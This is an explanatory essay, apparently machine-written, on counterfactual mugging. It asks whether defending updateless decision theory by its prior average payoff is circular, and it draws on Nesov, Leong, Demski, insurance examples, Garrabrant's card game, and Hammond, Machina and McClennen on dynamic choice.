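# Is it circular to judge decision procedures by their average payoff across counterfactual branches?

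## Counterfactual mugging and the two ways of calculating

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An agent can do this once at the start and stick to the resulting plan, or recalculate whenever it learns something. The two approaches usually lead to the same choices. When they don't, an agent who sticks to the plan may have to accept a guaranteed loss for the sake of a gain it would have had if a coin had landed the other way.

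Defenders of sticking to the plan point out that it has a higher average payoff. Critics answer that this average includes outcomes the agent knows did not happen, and that the defence is circular because the dispute is about whether to count those outcomes. The usual test case is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

### The case

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a being named Omega that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies. Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and so it asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The question is whether the agent should pay.

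Nesov added several stipulations to rule out easy reasons for paying or refusing. Omega is honest, so the agent cannot refuse on the ground that the story is probably a trick. The choice will affect nothing else in the world, and the agent will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot improve the agent's reputation or how Omega treats it next time. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed, so it has no earlier promise to keep.

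Nesov's remaining stipulation is that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in all but a negligible share of worlds. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin would land both ways, in different worlds, and an agent who paid on tails could take comfort in another self who really is $10,000 richer. With the deterministic coin, almost no version of the agent receives the $10,000.

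A deterministic coin can still give even odds. One commenter on Nesov's post observed that the odds need only be 50/50 from the agent's point of view, and that Omega might even be predicting a toss it will make in a thousand years. Another commenter added that Omega's foreknowledge of the coin must not have influenced whether it made the bet. If Omega approached only people it already knew to be on the losing side, the calculation in favour of paying would no longer hold.

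A third reader offered an everyday version. Two $100 tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. A friend buys one for you while you are out, picks the loser, and asks for his $100 back. Some readers would repay him. Others replied that you have a friendship to protect, and that nothing in the story says the friend would give you a prize only if you were willing to repay him for a losing ticket. Nesov's case involves no friendship, and the prize does depend on your willingness to pay when you lose.

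### Origin, and a warning about heads and tails

Nesov posted the case in March 2009, but he may not have been the first to describe one like it. A comment in his thread quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar met in the god's place. The comment says that von Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, but by the comment's own dating his story came first. The two cases have the same structure, except that von Korff's meetings happen daily, so a generous traveller can expect to collect a gold coin eventually. In Nesov's version, the person asked to pay has no such prospect. The 2007 date rests on the comment's quotation.

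Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) brought the case to a wider audience that July, using sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Yudkowsky credited Nesov with inventing it independently and mentioned a related dilemma in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. In Yudkowsky's version, Omega asks for the money on *heads*. Other writers also switch sides, sometimes without noticing. LessWrong's reference entry on the case has Omega ask on tails, but later puts the payer's gain on tails too. From here on, tails always means the branch in which Omega asks, whichever side the source uses.

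### The sum before the toss and the sum after it

A *branch* is one way a chance event can turn out, with everything that follows from it. Counterfactual mugging has two branches, heads and tails. Before the toss, both are *open possibilities*, meaning the agent's evidence rules out neither. Once Omega reports tails, heads becomes a *counterfactual branch*, one the agent knows did not happen.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here the agent has a decision to make only when Omega asks for money, so the only two policies that matter are paying if asked and refusing if asked. If the coin lands heads, Omega predicts which of these policies the agent has, so an agent disposed to pay on tails can earn money on heads.

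| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Prior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column holds the *prior average*: the policy's payoff in each branch, weighted by the probabilities held before the coin is seen, and summed. For paying it is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and for refusing it is $0. By this sum the agent should pay.

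Now take the sum again after Omega has reported tails. The probability of heads has fallen to 0 and that of tails has risen to 1. Paying is worth

0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100,

and refusing is still worth $0. By this sum the agent should keep its money.

An *updateful* agent chooses the act with the best expected payoff given what it has observed, so it refuses to pay. An *updateless* agent chooses the act prescribed by the policy with the best prior average payoff, so it pays. Despite its name, an updateless agent remembers how the coin landed, and it can act differently in different circumstances because a policy may assign a different act to each observation. But it picks the policy using the probabilities the branches had before it observed anything.

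The two sides disagree about whether the heads column still belongs in the sum once the coin has landed tails. Neither sum contains a mistake, and both sides could agree on every entry in the table. The size of the prize hardly matters. With a fair coin, paying has the better prior average whenever the reward exceeds the cost, so an updateless agent would give up $100 on tails for the sake of $101 on heads, for a prior average gain of 50 cents. An updateful agent would refuse even if the prize on heads were a billion dollars.

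The prior average also depends on what the agent takes as given before the toss. A reader in the thread invented "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a box releases No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the paying policy averages (1 − p) × $4,950 and the refusing policy averages p × $10,000, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. (Another reader got 9/29, or about 0.31, by setting the amount Omega asks for at $1,000.) The original counterfactual mugging stipulates that Omega is present and No-mega is not, so only the coin is uncertain.

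The same conflict between the two sums can arise without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game and treats it as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks but cannot see her face, then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High and say 1, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she holds. So when Alice sees a Low card, she faces the same kind of choice as Nesov's agent. Hiding the card costs her a certain 25 cents, but hiding belongs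 to the policy with the better prior average.

### What the main decision theories recommend

The two established theories both rank acts by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the outcome is (dollars will do here). They differ over which expectation to use. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives the standard definitions. An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent does a. An agent who follows *causal decision theory* picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. The theories can recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it.

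The evidential and causal calculations give the same answer here. The evidential agent has already seen tails, so paying would give it no further evidence about the coin. The causal agent cannot make the coin land heads by paying. Each agent compares −$100 with $0 and refuses, as the LessWrong entry reports for both theories.

*Updateless decision theory* goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Its adherents choose by the prior average, so they pay. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in it. The first is policy selection, in which the agent chooses a whole mapping from observations to actions, then looks up the action for what it has observed. The second is that the agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs or someone predicts it. Policy selection keeps the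 heads branch in the average after the agent sees tails, and the link between the algorithm and its prediction lets a choice on tails settle what Omega predicted. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) builds both into the case by assuming that the decision affects the heads-universe and the tails-universe, and that the two have equal weight.

It is unclear whether an agent following Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a relative of this theory, would pay. In July 2009, before Dai's August post, Yudkowsky was sure that an agent whose decisions hold up under its own reflection must pay, but he admitted that he had no general theory that gave that answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but could not say formally what that meant. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* page says the timeless agent refuses because it asks what it would have committed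 to given everything it has observed so far, while the LessWrong entry calls its answer undefined.

### Committing in advance

Under each of the theories, an agent who hears of Omega's deal before the toss should *precommit* to paying, which means binding itself in advance to pay. Nesov described a way to do this, in which the agent signs a contract with a third party and forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. If the coin lands tails, paying then loses $100 and refusing loses $1,000, so even an updateful agent pays. Before the toss, signing is worth $4,950 and not signing is worth $0, so the contract is worth buying for any fee below $4,950.

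Followers of causal decision theory can accept all of this. As Soares and Fallenstein note, that theory recommends paying for the chance to precommit. The commitment must come early enough to influence Omega's prediction, because a causal reasoner sees no benefit in trying to influence a prediction already made. With that condition, few points in this field are more widely accepted, and the LessWrong entry limits the dispute to agents who did not precommit.

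Agreement about the contract doesn't settle that dispute, because an agent that is bound in the strict sense has no later decision to make. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave behind a smaller sum next to it. He calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. By committing, he means turning one's future self into something like an automaton, which executes the plan and no longer weighs its information and goals. An agent bound in this way makes no choice when the coin lands tails, because it already chose to pay when it could still win $10,000.

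A separate question is whether a decision rule is to blame when it leads agents who cannot bind themselves to disaster. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in such cases, arguing that a disaster does not count against a rule if it befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves. In reply, Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

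Nesov's agent never bound itself to pay, because it learned of the deal and the result of the coin flip at the same moment. One commenter in the thread thought this settled the matter, since an agent can precommit only before the flip and Omega is asking for a commitment after it. Those who would pay hold that the agent should do now what it would have bound itself to do if it had known of the deal before the flip.

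## The objection that the average assumes what it should prove

In December 2019 Chris Leong, who wrote a series of LessWrong posts on counterfactual mugging, asked other readers why anyone should pay. He leaned towards paying, but he thought it was harder to justify than most people suppose. A refuser can accept that refusing would have cost $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but deny that this matters once it has landed tails. A defender of paying therefore cannot persuade the refuser by repeating it.

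Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, took up the question, and during their exchange Leong raised the stakes. Suppose the agent on tails must give up a hand, and that on heads the same arrangement would have saved its life. Demski thought this could still be a good deal, because it could just as well have been the agent's life at risk, and he added that agents who reason this way do better on average. Leong objected to the last point, and later set out his objection in three steps:

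1. The defender wants to show that we should take counterfactuals into account when we make decisions.
2. The defender argues that this way of deciding does better on average.
3. "The average includes the very counterfactuals whose value is in question."

Step 2 therefore persuades only someone who already accepts what the defender set out to show in step 1. Leong argued that we need an independent reason to care about worlds we know we are not in before we care about an average that includes them.

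Leong agreed with Demski that people should pay and should reason updatelessly, but for a different reason. He told Demski that he had started from the updateful view until recently. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma had changed his mind, and he preferred it as an argument because it seemed to him to need fewer assumptions. Demski denied that his argument followed the three steps, since his case for paying begins from the fact that we are thinking about the problem in advance.

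### The argument with its premises written out

Leong's three steps describe the defender's argument only in outline. Written out in full, it has two premises:

- Premise 1: Paying has a higher prior average than refusing.
- Premise 2: An agent should act on the policy with the highest prior average, even after learning which branch is actual.
- Conclusion: An agent who sees tails should pay.

Premise 1 is the comparison between $4,950 and $0. A refuser can check the arithmetic and accept it without conceding anything, because it makes no claim about what anyone should do. Any circularity must therefore be in premise 2.

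Most of premise 2 is uncontroversial too. Before the toss, an updateful agent also ranks policies by their prior average, which is why it would buy Nesov's contract. The controversial part is the phrase "even after learning which branch is actual". A refuser thinks the prior average was the right guide only until Omega reported tails.

Readers can easily overlook this premise because "payers do better on average" sounds like a report of results. One reader told Leong to just ask which algorithm wins. Leong replied that anyone who tried to find out by experiment would first have to decide whose results to count. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each face Omega, and the coin lands heads for exactly half of each group. The 500 payers who get heads collect a total of $5 million and the 500 who get tails hand over a total of $50,000, so the payers average $4,950 each. The refusers average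 nothing. But if the experimenter counts only the agents who saw tails, the payers average a loss of $100 and the refusers, who still average nothing, do better. Both sets of figures are correct, so the experimenter has to choose between them on other grounds, and after making that choice doesn't need to run the experiment.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, someone who takes only the closed box gets $1 million in the actual world. Leong observed that an agent in Newcomb's problem wants to have been precommitted and, by acting as though it was, finds that it was. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails would rather not have been committed to paying, and if it refuses, it finds that it wasn't. LessWrong's index entry for *Counterfactual Mugging* calls this a "mixed-upside" case, in which the benefits of updateless choice go to other possible selves. No payer who saw tails ends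 up richer than a refuser who saw tails, so a defender of paying cannot cite such a case. The $10,000 supports paying only if the agent should still give weight to the branch that contains it, and premise 2 supplies that weight.

Leong made the same point with Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky used it to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, whatever one's decision theory recommends. An agent who has seen tails can use it just as well to justify keeping the $100.

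### Which kind of circularity

People call an argument circular for several different reasons, and the objection is stronger on some of them than on others.

The simplest kind of circular argument restates its conclusion as a premise. For example, someone who argues that a bridge is safe because crossing it is not dangerous has made the same claim twice.

A less obvious fault is begging the question, which means relying on a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. An example is the argument that execution is wrong because it is murder and murder is wrong. Neither premise repeats the conclusion, but murder means wrongful killing, so someone who doubts that execution is wrong will doubt that it is murder for the same reason.

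Philosophers also speak of rule-circularity or epistemic circularity, where someone assesses a method by using that method. The standard example is induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. If I trust induction because it has worked so far, I am using induction to infer that it will keep working.

The argument for paying does not restate its conclusion. Premise 2 is a general rule that mentions neither Omega nor the $100, and an agent following it would refuse if the prize on heads were only $50. The conclusion requires both premises.

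However, the defender in Leong's first step wants to show something more general than that the agent should pay, namely that counterfactuals should count in decisions at all. With that as the conclusion, the argument becomes: updateless choice has the best prior average; agents should choose in whatever way has the best prior average, even after learning which branch is actual; therefore agents should choose updatelessly. The first premise is now true by the definition of updateless choice, and the second restates the conclusion. The appeal to the average therefore assumes the updateless rule when used to argue for it, although it has two substantive premises when used to argue only for paying in a particular case.

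The charge that fits best is begging the question, and it applies to both versions. Whether it succeeds depends on whether a refuser has any independent reason to accept premise 2. We ordinarily average over branches because we have to act without knowing which one we are in. That is a good reason to use the prior average before the toss, but not afterwards, when the agent knows which branch it is in. A defender who offers only the average has therefore given the refuser no reason to accept the disputed part of premise 2.

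The premises of every valid argument jointly guarantee its conclusion, and someone determined to reject the conclusion can always reject a premise. That alone is not a fault. Premise 1 helps guarantee the conclusion without begging the question, because someone who refuses to pay can confirm it by doing the arithmetic. Premise 2 is different because the refuser's doubt about it is the same as their doubt about paying.

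A premise can beg the question and still be true. Whether it begs the question also depends on the audience. Leong remarked that people who already reason updatelessly don't need persuading, so the only audience that matters is people who start out reasoning updatefully. For them, the defender can repair the argument by giving a separate reason for premise 2, but the objection rules out using the size of the average as that reason.

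The remaining charge, that the defender assesses a method by that same method, is also true. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest prior average payoff, so no rival can beat it when we score agents by that average. Induction could at least fail by its own standard, since a run of failed predictions would count against it. Updateless choice cannot fail when the prior average is the score, so a win is not evidence of anything.

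But we could say something similar about scoring an updateful agent by its expected payoff after it has seen tails, and whether the refuser's standard is any better founded is a separate dispute. The problem may be general. In a later post, *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong points to Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that there may be no performance metric for comparing decision theories, because choosing the metric may already require having settled on a theory. If Oesterheld is right, this form of the charge gives us a reason not to treat the $4,950 as a neutral measurement, but no reason to prefer the refuser's side.

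### Whether the objection proves too much

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an option's expected utility using all of its possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. Every expected-value calculation therefore gives weight to outcomes that never occur. If that were the fault in the defender's argument, nobody could defend buying insurance.

Take a homeowner whose house is worth $300,000 and stands a 1 in 100 chance of burning down in the coming fire season. In May, an insurer offers to cover it for $2,500. Leaving aside everything but the money, going without insurance has an expected cost of

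0.01 × $300,000 = $3,000,

so the cover is worth buying. October comes and there has been no fire. The homeowner is $2,500 poorer than if she had gone without, and the fire that made the purchase sensible never happened. Few people would call her decision a mistake.

The critic of the average can agree. In May the homeowner had to choose without knowing whether there would be a fire. When we call her decision good in October, we do use a branch that we now know did not happen, but we are judging what she did in May by what she knew then. The critic objects to an act done *after* the agent knows what happened, for the sake of a branch that the agent's own evidence has ruled out.

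To get a case like that, we have to change the story. Suppose the homeowner bought nothing in May. In October, after a season without fires, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor turns up and asks her for $2,500. Had her house burned down, it says, it would have given her $300,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay in October if there was no fire. She had never heard of the arrangement before. If she has the policy of paying, she loses $2,500 in the 99 per cent of cases without a fire and nothing overall in the rest, for a prior average cost of

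0.99 × $2,500 = $2,475.

If her policy is to refuse, her prior average cost is $3,000, the same as for any uninsured owner. A policy of paying costs $525 less on average. Yet she can see that her house is undamaged, and paying now will leave her $2,500 worse off than refusing.

Her decision in October is a version of counterfactual mugging that involves a house. The calculation looks much like the one that justified buying insurance in May, and I suspect this similarity is a large part of why premise 2 is attractive. But the usual case for insurance doesn't apply in October, because insurance bought in May would have protected her against something that might happen, and she now knows that it didn't.

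The line between the two cases depends on what the homeowner knows, not on whether the event lies in the past. Suppose she spent the whole summer abroad without news, and an ordinary insurer then offers her cover for the season just ended. Neither of them knows whether the house is standing. The fire has either happened or not, but for her it remains an open possibility, and at a 1 in 100 chance the $2,500 policy is as good a purchase as it was in May. (People did insure ships this way, "lost or not lost", when a vessel at sea might already have sunk.) Once a neighbour calls to say the house is fine, the fire becomes a counterfactual branch, and she no longer has a reason to buy the policy.

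A calculation that uses the homeowner's current probabilities excludes such branches without a special rule, just as the sum taken after the toss excluded heads. The objection to premise 2 therefore applies only when someone restores a branch's old probability after learning that the branch did not happen, which ordinary expected-value reasoning does not do.

That answers the worry, but it does not show that counterfactual branches *should* count for nothing. People nearly always buy insurance while the loss is still an open possibility, so the practice fits equally well with the view that only open possibilities matter and the view that one should follow the best policy as judged from the start. Ordinary insurance therefore does not prove premise 2 true or false.

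### Leong's later thesis about counterfactuals

Leong later defended another claim about circularity, which is easy to confuse with his objection to Demski. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he argues that counterfactuals, claims about what would happen if things were different, are part of how people make sense of the world, and that nobody can explain or justify them without using them.

Leong reaches this conclusion by asking why we don't construct crazy counterfactuals. Why shouldn't he believe, for example, that the world would explode if he published his post? The natural answer is that agents who reasoned like that would do badly. But to show this, we have to imagine agents with different views about what is possible, place them in various worlds, and compare the results, which requires some view of our own about which worlds are possible. Leong argues that an agent that judges others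 using the same set of possible worlds on which it built its decision theory will approve of those who share that set and find fault with those whose different set leads them to choose differently, so it will confirm whatever it believed about possibility at the start.

In January 2022 Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on this idea. The winner, who writes as tailcalled, tried to make the circle smaller in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and those that handle their surroundings well leave more descendants. On this account, creatures that reason about causes became common because they replicated more. This describes only what happened, without any claim about what would have happened otherwise. Tailcalled admitted that the circle may return when we explain *why* they replicated more. According to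 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would instead avoid the circle by analysing counterfactuals in terms of laws of nature or of explanations, although these analyses are controversial.

If one of these attempts succeeded, it would threaten Leong's later thesis but not his objection to the average. The refuser already accepts that a payer would have received $10,000 had the coin landed heads, and asks why that should affect what to do on tails. Even a perfect, non-circular account of what makes it true would not answer that question.

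Leong's later thesis would not help the refuser either, even if it were right. Someone who keeps the $100 has compared keeping it with paying, and so has considered what would happen if they did something they are not going to do. Tailcalled calls such claims about one's own possible actions "decision counterfactuals". Payers and refusers both depend on them, so any circularity in counterfactuals in general is a problem for both sides.

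Leong is also more forgiving of this later circle, because he thinks a circular justification may be better than none. His example in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022) comes from Stephen Casper, another LessWrong author, who imagined a designer outside the universe using causal decision theory to work out how an agent inside it should choose. The designer concludes that the agent should use functional decision theory, a relative of the timeless and updateless theories. Leong asks why we should trust a recommendation that implies the theory behind it was a mistake. He answers that we have to start reasoning from somewhere, and can then adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

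A defender of paying might ask for the same leniency towards premise 2, arguing that if we can accept a circle in our concept of a counterfactual, we can accept one in the case for the prior average. But a person who distrusted all counterfactuals would have no way to choose, because every decision requires comparing actions, at least one of which they won't take. A person who distrusts only premise 2 can still choose by averaging over open possibilities alone, as an updateful agent does in every decision.

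## When averaging over branches changes the answer and when it does not

Updateful and updateless agents usually make the same choices. They choose differently only when a problem has a particular structure, which a little algebra makes clear.

### Problems in which the two sums agree

Write o for a branch that the agent can recognise once it is in it, P(o) for the branch's prior probability, and π for a policy, so that π(o) is the act the policy prescribes in branch o. A problem is *separable* if the payoff in each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. We can then write the payoff as u(o, π(o)), and the prior average of a policy is

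the sum over o of P(o) · u(o, π(o)).

Each act appears in exactly one term of this sum. Now let π* be a policy that picks the best act in every branch. Its lead over any rival policy π is

the sum over o of P(o) · [u(o, π*(o)) − u(o, π(o))].

No bracket is negative, because π*(o) is the best act available in that branch, and no probability is negative, so no rival has a higher prior average than π*. Conversely, if a policy prescribes a worse act in some branch with positive probability, swapping in the best act raises that branch's term without changing the others, so the policy did not have the best average. In a separable problem, then, updateful and updateless agents can differ only in how they break ties.

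Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land, and a dealer then offers the agent a token for $10. The token is worth $25 if the coin landed heads and $6 if it landed tails.

| Policy | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Prior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy either way | $15 | −$4 | $5.50 |
| Buy only on heads | $15 | $0 | $7.50 |
| Buy only on tails | $0 | −$4 | −$2 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent picks the policy in the second row. An updateful agent does not use the table, but it acts the same way. On heads it compares $15 with $0 and buys, and on tails it compares −$4 with $0 and declines.

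*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, lists the proof's conditions. The agent's plan must not alter the probabilities, an observation must only reveal which branch is actual, and the agent must update on it in the standard Bayesian way. The agent must also be free to combine any act in one branch with any act in another. If the dealer required the same answer for heads and tails, the second row would disappear and the best remaining policy would be to buy on both, at a loss on tails.

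### Problems in which they can disagree

In counterfactual mugging the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Let x be 1 if the agent's policy is to pay on tails and 0 if it is to refuse. The prior average is

0.5 × $10,000x − 0.5 × $100x = $4,950x.

Here the act on tails appears in both terms, so we can no longer improve one term without affecting the other. The tails term is highest when x is 0, but the whole sum is highest when x is 1, so the two procedures can disagree.

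The two can still agree in a problem of this kind, as they do when Omega's prize is smaller than the $100 it asks for. Disagreement requires that the act which is worse in the agent's own branch does enough good elsewhere to outweigh the loss, with each effect weighted by its branch's prior probability. (In some problems every branch gains from such a connection, but in counterfactual mugging the tails branch only loses.)

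This matters for premise 2, the claim that an agent should keep following the policy with the best prior average after it learns which branch is actual. The long record of people who planned by averages and prospered does not support this premise, because an updateful agent does equally well in separable problems. The two procedures' averages differ only where acts in one branch affect payoffs in another. The record does not support the refuser either, since ordinary decisions such as buying insurance fit both procedures equally well.

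Premise 2 also requires averaging dollars, and someone could agree to rank policies before the toss but use another rule to rank them. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* calculates how large Omega's prize must be for an updateless agent to pay the $100 under three different rules. An agent who averages dollars needs a prize of more than $100. An agent who starts with $1,000 and averages the logarithm of its final wealth needs more than $111.11. The third rule comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets a cautious agent give less weight to good outcomes that are not certain. An agent who gives a half-chance of the better outcome a weight of only one quarter needs more than $300, so it would refuse to pay if the prize were $250, even though it chose its policy before the toss.

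### How a card player can stand in for Omega

Alice's card game against Bob, in which she may show her card before he guesses, is the invention of Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*. His rules give Bob a stake as well. If Bob states probability p that the card is High, he loses p² dollars when it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars when it is High. Suppose he really thinks the probability is q. His expected loss is

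q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. Bob therefore does best by stating his honest opinion.

Alice loses p² whichever card she holds. Half the cards are High, so if Bob understands her policy, his honest estimates average one half whatever that policy is. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, a measure of how widely it spreads. Alice's average loss is therefore

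¼ + the variance of Bob's estimate.

If she never shows a card, the variance of Bob's estimates is zero and her average loss is 25 cents. Showing every Low card raises the variance to ¼, which raises her average loss to 50 cents. If she shows half of the Low cards, Bob puts the chance that a hidden card is High at two thirds, and her average loss is about 33 cents. No policy can beat 25 cents, because anything Bob learns about the card spreads his estimates out.

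Alice's policy of hiding a Low card protects her in the branch where she is dealt a High one. In that branch, hiding her card gives it away only if she would have shown a Low card.

Omega has one job in counterfactual mugging, which is to make the payoff on heads depend on what the agent would do on tails. Bob does that job by drawing an inference from a card he cannot see. He needs some idea of how Alice plays, but he need not be infallible. Suppose he assumes that she hides every card unless he finds out otherwise, and that if she has a habit of showing Low cards he finds out with probability a. Her average loss from the habit, in dollars, is

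½ × [a × 1 + (1 − a) × ¼] = (1 + 3a)/8,

which exceeds the 25 cents she loses by hiding whenever a is above one third. If Bob never found out, a would be 0, the problem would be separable, and Alice should show her Low card.

According to LessWrong's index entry for *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant prefers the poker version because Omega seems to be playing a trick on the agent, whereas Alice creates the situation herself by wanting to keep a secret. (The entry also says that always showing does better on average, when it actually does worse.) A real poker player has another reason to hide cards, since opponents remember, but Garrabrant removes it by having Alice play only once. An updateful Alice can accept every figure above and still show her Low card. The game removes distrust of Omega as a reason to refuse to pay, but it gives no new reason to accept premise 2.

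### Hammond's principle

Two decades before Nesov's post, economists and philosophers were arguing about whether branches that can no longer happen should affect a choice. Their standard cases have no predictor. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells one that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball gives the agent a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

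If the orange prize is also $1 million, many people plan to take the certain million after a white ball, because that plan makes them millionaires whatever happens. If the orange prize is nothing, many plan to gamble, since they will probably leave with nothing anyway. But once they have drawn a white ball, the orange prize is out of reach, and they face the same choice in both versions. If they now consider that choice by itself, they will abandon their plan in one of the versions, whichever option they prefer.

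The urn is a separable problem, because what a white ball pays depends only on the choice made after a white ball. Even so, these people's plans differ from their later choices. The proof assumed that the planner scores a policy by adding up one term per branch. These people don't, because what they want after a white ball depends on what an orange ball would have paid. Their conflict comes from their preferences rather than from the payoffs, as it does with Omega in counterfactual mugging.

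Peter Hammond's principle of consequentialism rules such preferences out. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* explains the term as evaluating an act solely by the consequences it may induce. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, say that in a sequence of choices, each choice depends only on what could still occur, so an agent treats the rest of a longer problem exactly as it would treat the same problem standing alone. In 1988 Hammond proved that an agent who obeys the principle in every finite decision tree, and whose preferences have no sudden jumps, must rank its options by expected utility at each point where it has information.

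This theorem does not cover Nesov's case, so a refuser cannot use it against premise 2. Hammond's earlier work and *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) both deal with finite decision trees, diagrams in which each path of choices and chance events ends in a definite consequence. In Nesov's story, the path "the coin lands heads" has no definite consequence, because it ends in $10,000 or in nothing depending on what the agent would have done on a different path.

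The principle's second requirement counts against the refuser. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond as holding that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of recommended behaviour. An agent should therefore get the same consequences whether it plans everything at the start or chooses one act at a time. But an agent who plans before Omega's toss will pay, while one who waits for tails and then ignores heads will refuse. Nobody can meet both requirements here, so the payer gives up the rule that unreachable branches are irrelevant, and the refuser gives up the rule that planning ahead and choosing step by step must have the same consequences.

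### Machina's reply

Mark Machina defended the people with the urn. In his best-known example, a parent has one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that the parent prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks for another toss. Hammond's principle supports him, because the remaining options are the same as before. The parent answers that the son has already had his chance.

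Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, concludes that a risk someone has borne can matter to a later choice even if the risked outcome never happened. Lotito describes the procedure this implies. After the white ball is drawn, the agent still compares the complete original lotteries, including the orange prize, by its original preferences. It therefore carries out its plan in both versions.

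This resembles premise 2, since the agent keeps using the ranking it had at the start. But Machina's reason is that some people care about more than final prizes. Bradley and Stefánsson develop a version of this idea for a similar coin toss between two people, suggesting that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if a person's attitudes to uncertain prospects are themselves among that person's ends, we cannot prove those attitudes irrational by pointing to the sequences of choices they produce.

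That is an independent reason to look back at unreachable branches, but only for people with such goals. It doesn't apply to Nesov's agent, who wants money. The parent may also be concerned with the actual branch rather than a counterfactual one, since it is a fact about the actual branch that the son had a fair chance at the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether the description of an outcome should include chances. If it does, the parent's view is compatible with Hammond's.

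Machina's procedure alone does not lead an agent who averages dollars to pay Omega. If the heads branch pays X and stays in the sum, paying scores 0.5X − $50 and refusing scores 0.5X, so the agent refuses. Paying scores higher only if X is $10,000 for a payer and $0 for a refuser. The agent must therefore also assume that its act on tails determines what heads would have paid. The parent needs no such assumption, because no decision about a second toss could change the chance the son had in the first.

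### McClennen's resolute agent

McClennen answered that a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it. Lotito explains this with a case built on choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied. Suppose an agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Such preferences are common, though they violate expected utility theory. The agent can either enter a draw or take a side offer. The draw gives it nothing 66 per cent of the time and otherwise lets it choose between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. The side offer gives it a 34 per cent chance of $2,401 and a 66 per cent chance of $1.

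A *myopic* agent does whatever looks best at each moment. It enters the draw intending to gamble, then takes the $2,400 if it gets the choice. The side offer would have paid it a dollar more whether it won or lost, at the same odds. A *sophisticated* agent foresees its change of mind and takes the side offer. A *resolute* agent enters the draw and gambles as planned, although it would take the $2,400 if offered the same choice with no draw beforehand. Only the resolute agent gets the prospect that it ranked highest at the start.

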